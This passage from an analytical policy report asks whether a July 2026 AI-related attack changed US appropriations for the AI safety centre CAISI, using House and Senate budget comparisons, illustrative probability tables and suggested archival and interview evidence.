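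The attack may still have mattered. As in the example with three explanations, the campaign could explain the $100 million proposal while the attack improved its chances. Obernolte, Lofgren and Babin all supported more money in June, so their support in July is weak evidence of the attack's effect. A shift among people who had resisted the increase or taken no position, especially appropriators, would be stronger evidence.

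### One draft before the attack and one after

The fiscal 2027 appropriations allow a rare comparison, because the House committee wrote its bill before the attack and the Senate committee published its own afterwards.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is the subcommittee's draft from April. The full committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The accompanying report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), is dated 15 May. The July attack came after all of this, so it could not have influenced what the House committee proposed for CAISI.

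The Senate text came out on 12 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five bills together, 16 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Some of its figures may be older than the attack, although 16 weeks is ample time to change a line in an explanatory statement. The committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) has a time stamp of 1:47 p.m. on 12 November, but its heading still reads "June", with a blank for the day. In May, COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), from an association that lobbies for social science, had reported that the Senate committee hoped to start considering its bills in June.

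Congress funded CAISI through report language the year before, so any amounts the committees set for the centre should appear in the House report of 15 May and the Senate explanatory statement of 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for CAISI. NIST's slides give $1,299.8 million for the agency in the House bill, also without a line for the centre. These totals don't show whether the Senate offered CAISI more than the House did, and that will remain unknown until someone compares the CAISI amounts in the report and the explanatory statement.

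A higher Senate figure wouldn't be enough to show an effect, because the two chambers often disagree. The table compares their proposals for NIST.

| NIST, $ million | House | Senate | Senate compared with House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 1,280 | 1,600 | 25% higher |
| Fiscal 2027 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 15% lower |
| Fiscal 2027, leaving local projects out of the House figure | 1,025 | 1,100 | 7% higher |

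The summary doesn't specify whether the Senate's $1.1 billion includes local projects, so either of the last two rows could be the fair comparison. In both rows, the gap between the chambers is far from the previous year's. The chambers differ by more on the National Science Foundation, for which the House proposed $7.0 billion in fiscal 2027 and the Senate $8.8 billion. The gap between the chambers is not steady enough to subtract, and a Senate figure for CAISI a quarter above the House's would be unremarkable.

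A better comparison would use CAISI's own lines from both years. The fiscal 2026 lines would be in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* (July 2025) and the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (September 2025). To use invented figures, suppose the House proposed $10 million for CAISI in 2026 and the Senate $12 million, and for 2027 the House proposed $28 million and the Senate $45 million. The Senate figure was 20 per cent higher than the House figure in 2026, so the expected Senate figure for 2027 is $33.6 million, and the unexplained part is $11.4 million. But one earlier year is a very weak guide to what is usual, and the order of publication also changed. The Senate committee reported first in 2025, while in 2026 it published six months after the House and could take the House figure into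 account.

The analyst can decide in advance what each possible Senate figure would mean. The illustrative probabilities below start from a 20 per cent chance that the attack raised the sum above what the committee would otherwise have proposed.

| Senate figure for CAISI | Chance if the attack raised it | Chance if it did not | New probability that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11m or less | 5% | 30% | 4% |
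| About $20m, as in H.R. 9363 | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| About $28m, as in the request | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| Well above $28m but below $100m | 40% | 8% | 56% |
| $100m or more | 30% | 2% | 79% |

An increase from $10 million to $28 million would be large, but it would be evidence against the attack having had an effect, because the White House had requested exactly $28 million before the attack. On these numbers, even at $100 million there would be a one-in-five chance that the attack had added nothing. The first row isn't zero because the attack could also have prevented a cut.

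### The position in early December 2026

By early December, Congress had given CAISI no regular appropriation for fiscal 2027, and the stopgap law was about to expire. The Senate committee had released the last of its bills on 16 November. Its chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when members would meet to debate them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported a senior Democrat on the Senate defence subcommittee as saying that Congress still had to settle overall spending levels.

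If the stopgap holds CAISI to its fiscal 2026 rate, the centre receives about $2 million for the 72 days to 11 December, compared with $5.5 million at the level the White House requested. So the attack had not yet brought CAISI extra money through a regular appropriation, and the centre was probably still waiting for an increase that the administration had proposed before the attack.

A stopgap can contain exceptions, called anomalies, which let an agency spend at a higher rate before its full-year bill passes. An anomaly would have been a quick way to respond to an incident. Defense Daily reported that the White House had sent Congress a list of anomalies for the next stopgap, under a headline that mentioned munitions, a battleship and missile defence. A defence newspaper would focus on those items, so its account not mentioning CAISI is weak evidence that the White House left the centre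 off the list.

The attack may have had more effect on what appropriators asked agencies to do. In the text accompanying the Senate's financial services bill, released in November, appropriators expressed concern that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks and other financial institutions, and told the Treasury to brief them within 180 days of enactment, according to MeriTalk. The attack could have prompted this request, but so could the earlier concern over Mythos, and a request for a briefing doesn't show a change in research funding.

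### Records that would settle the two cases

The first official paper to contain the figure of £100 million would be the decisive record of how the British amount was set. If the department sent the Treasury a costed proposal for that amount before 22 March, the pause letter did not set the sum. If the proposal stood at, for example, £40 million that day and £100 million in April, the analyst would next check the advice to ministers between those dates for officials' reasons. To trace the purpose of the funding, the analyst needs successive drafts of the taskforce's terms of reference and its spending by type of work. Notes from the meeting of 24 May would help to separate the companies' influence from that of the public statement.

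People can request such papers under Britain's freedom of information law, but departments can withhold records about how they formed a policy. The government normally transfers files to the National Archives after 20 years, so the full record may not be public until the 2040s. Until then, researchers will have to rely on interviews for much of the missing evidence.

An interviewer should ask narrow questions. A former minister who is asked "Did the extinction statement matter?" may tell a flattering story about listening to scientists. The answer to "What was in the draft terms of reference on 29 May?" is harder to embellish, and someone else's diary or email can confirm it. Agreement between a Treasury official who had to find the money and an adviser who wanted it is stronger evidence than agreement between two advisers, because the official and the adviser have different reasons to distort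 the story.

In the American case, the best evidence would be the Senate committee's working draft from 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure. Comparing its CAISI line with the one published on 12 November would show whether the figure changed. The published bill's file name ends in "10", which may mean that nine earlier versions exist. If the figure changed, emails between subcommittee staff might show whether the attack, the White House request or Obernolte's lobbying was the reason. The federal freedom of information law does not cover Congress, so an analyst would have to get these documents from the staff.

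NIST's submissions to the Commerce Department and OMB would show when the $28 million first appeared and what reason officials gave for it. If the figure dates from September 2025, it predates the 2026 debate. The fiscal 2028 budget may be a better place to look for an effect of the attack. In mid-June NIST still listed the Commerce Department and White House reviews of that budget as steps to come, so officials had time to revise CAISI's figure after July. If a NIST draft from early July gave the centre $28 million and a September submission gave it $60 million, that would be stronger evidence than anything said at the hearing, especially if documents written in between mentioned Hugging Face.
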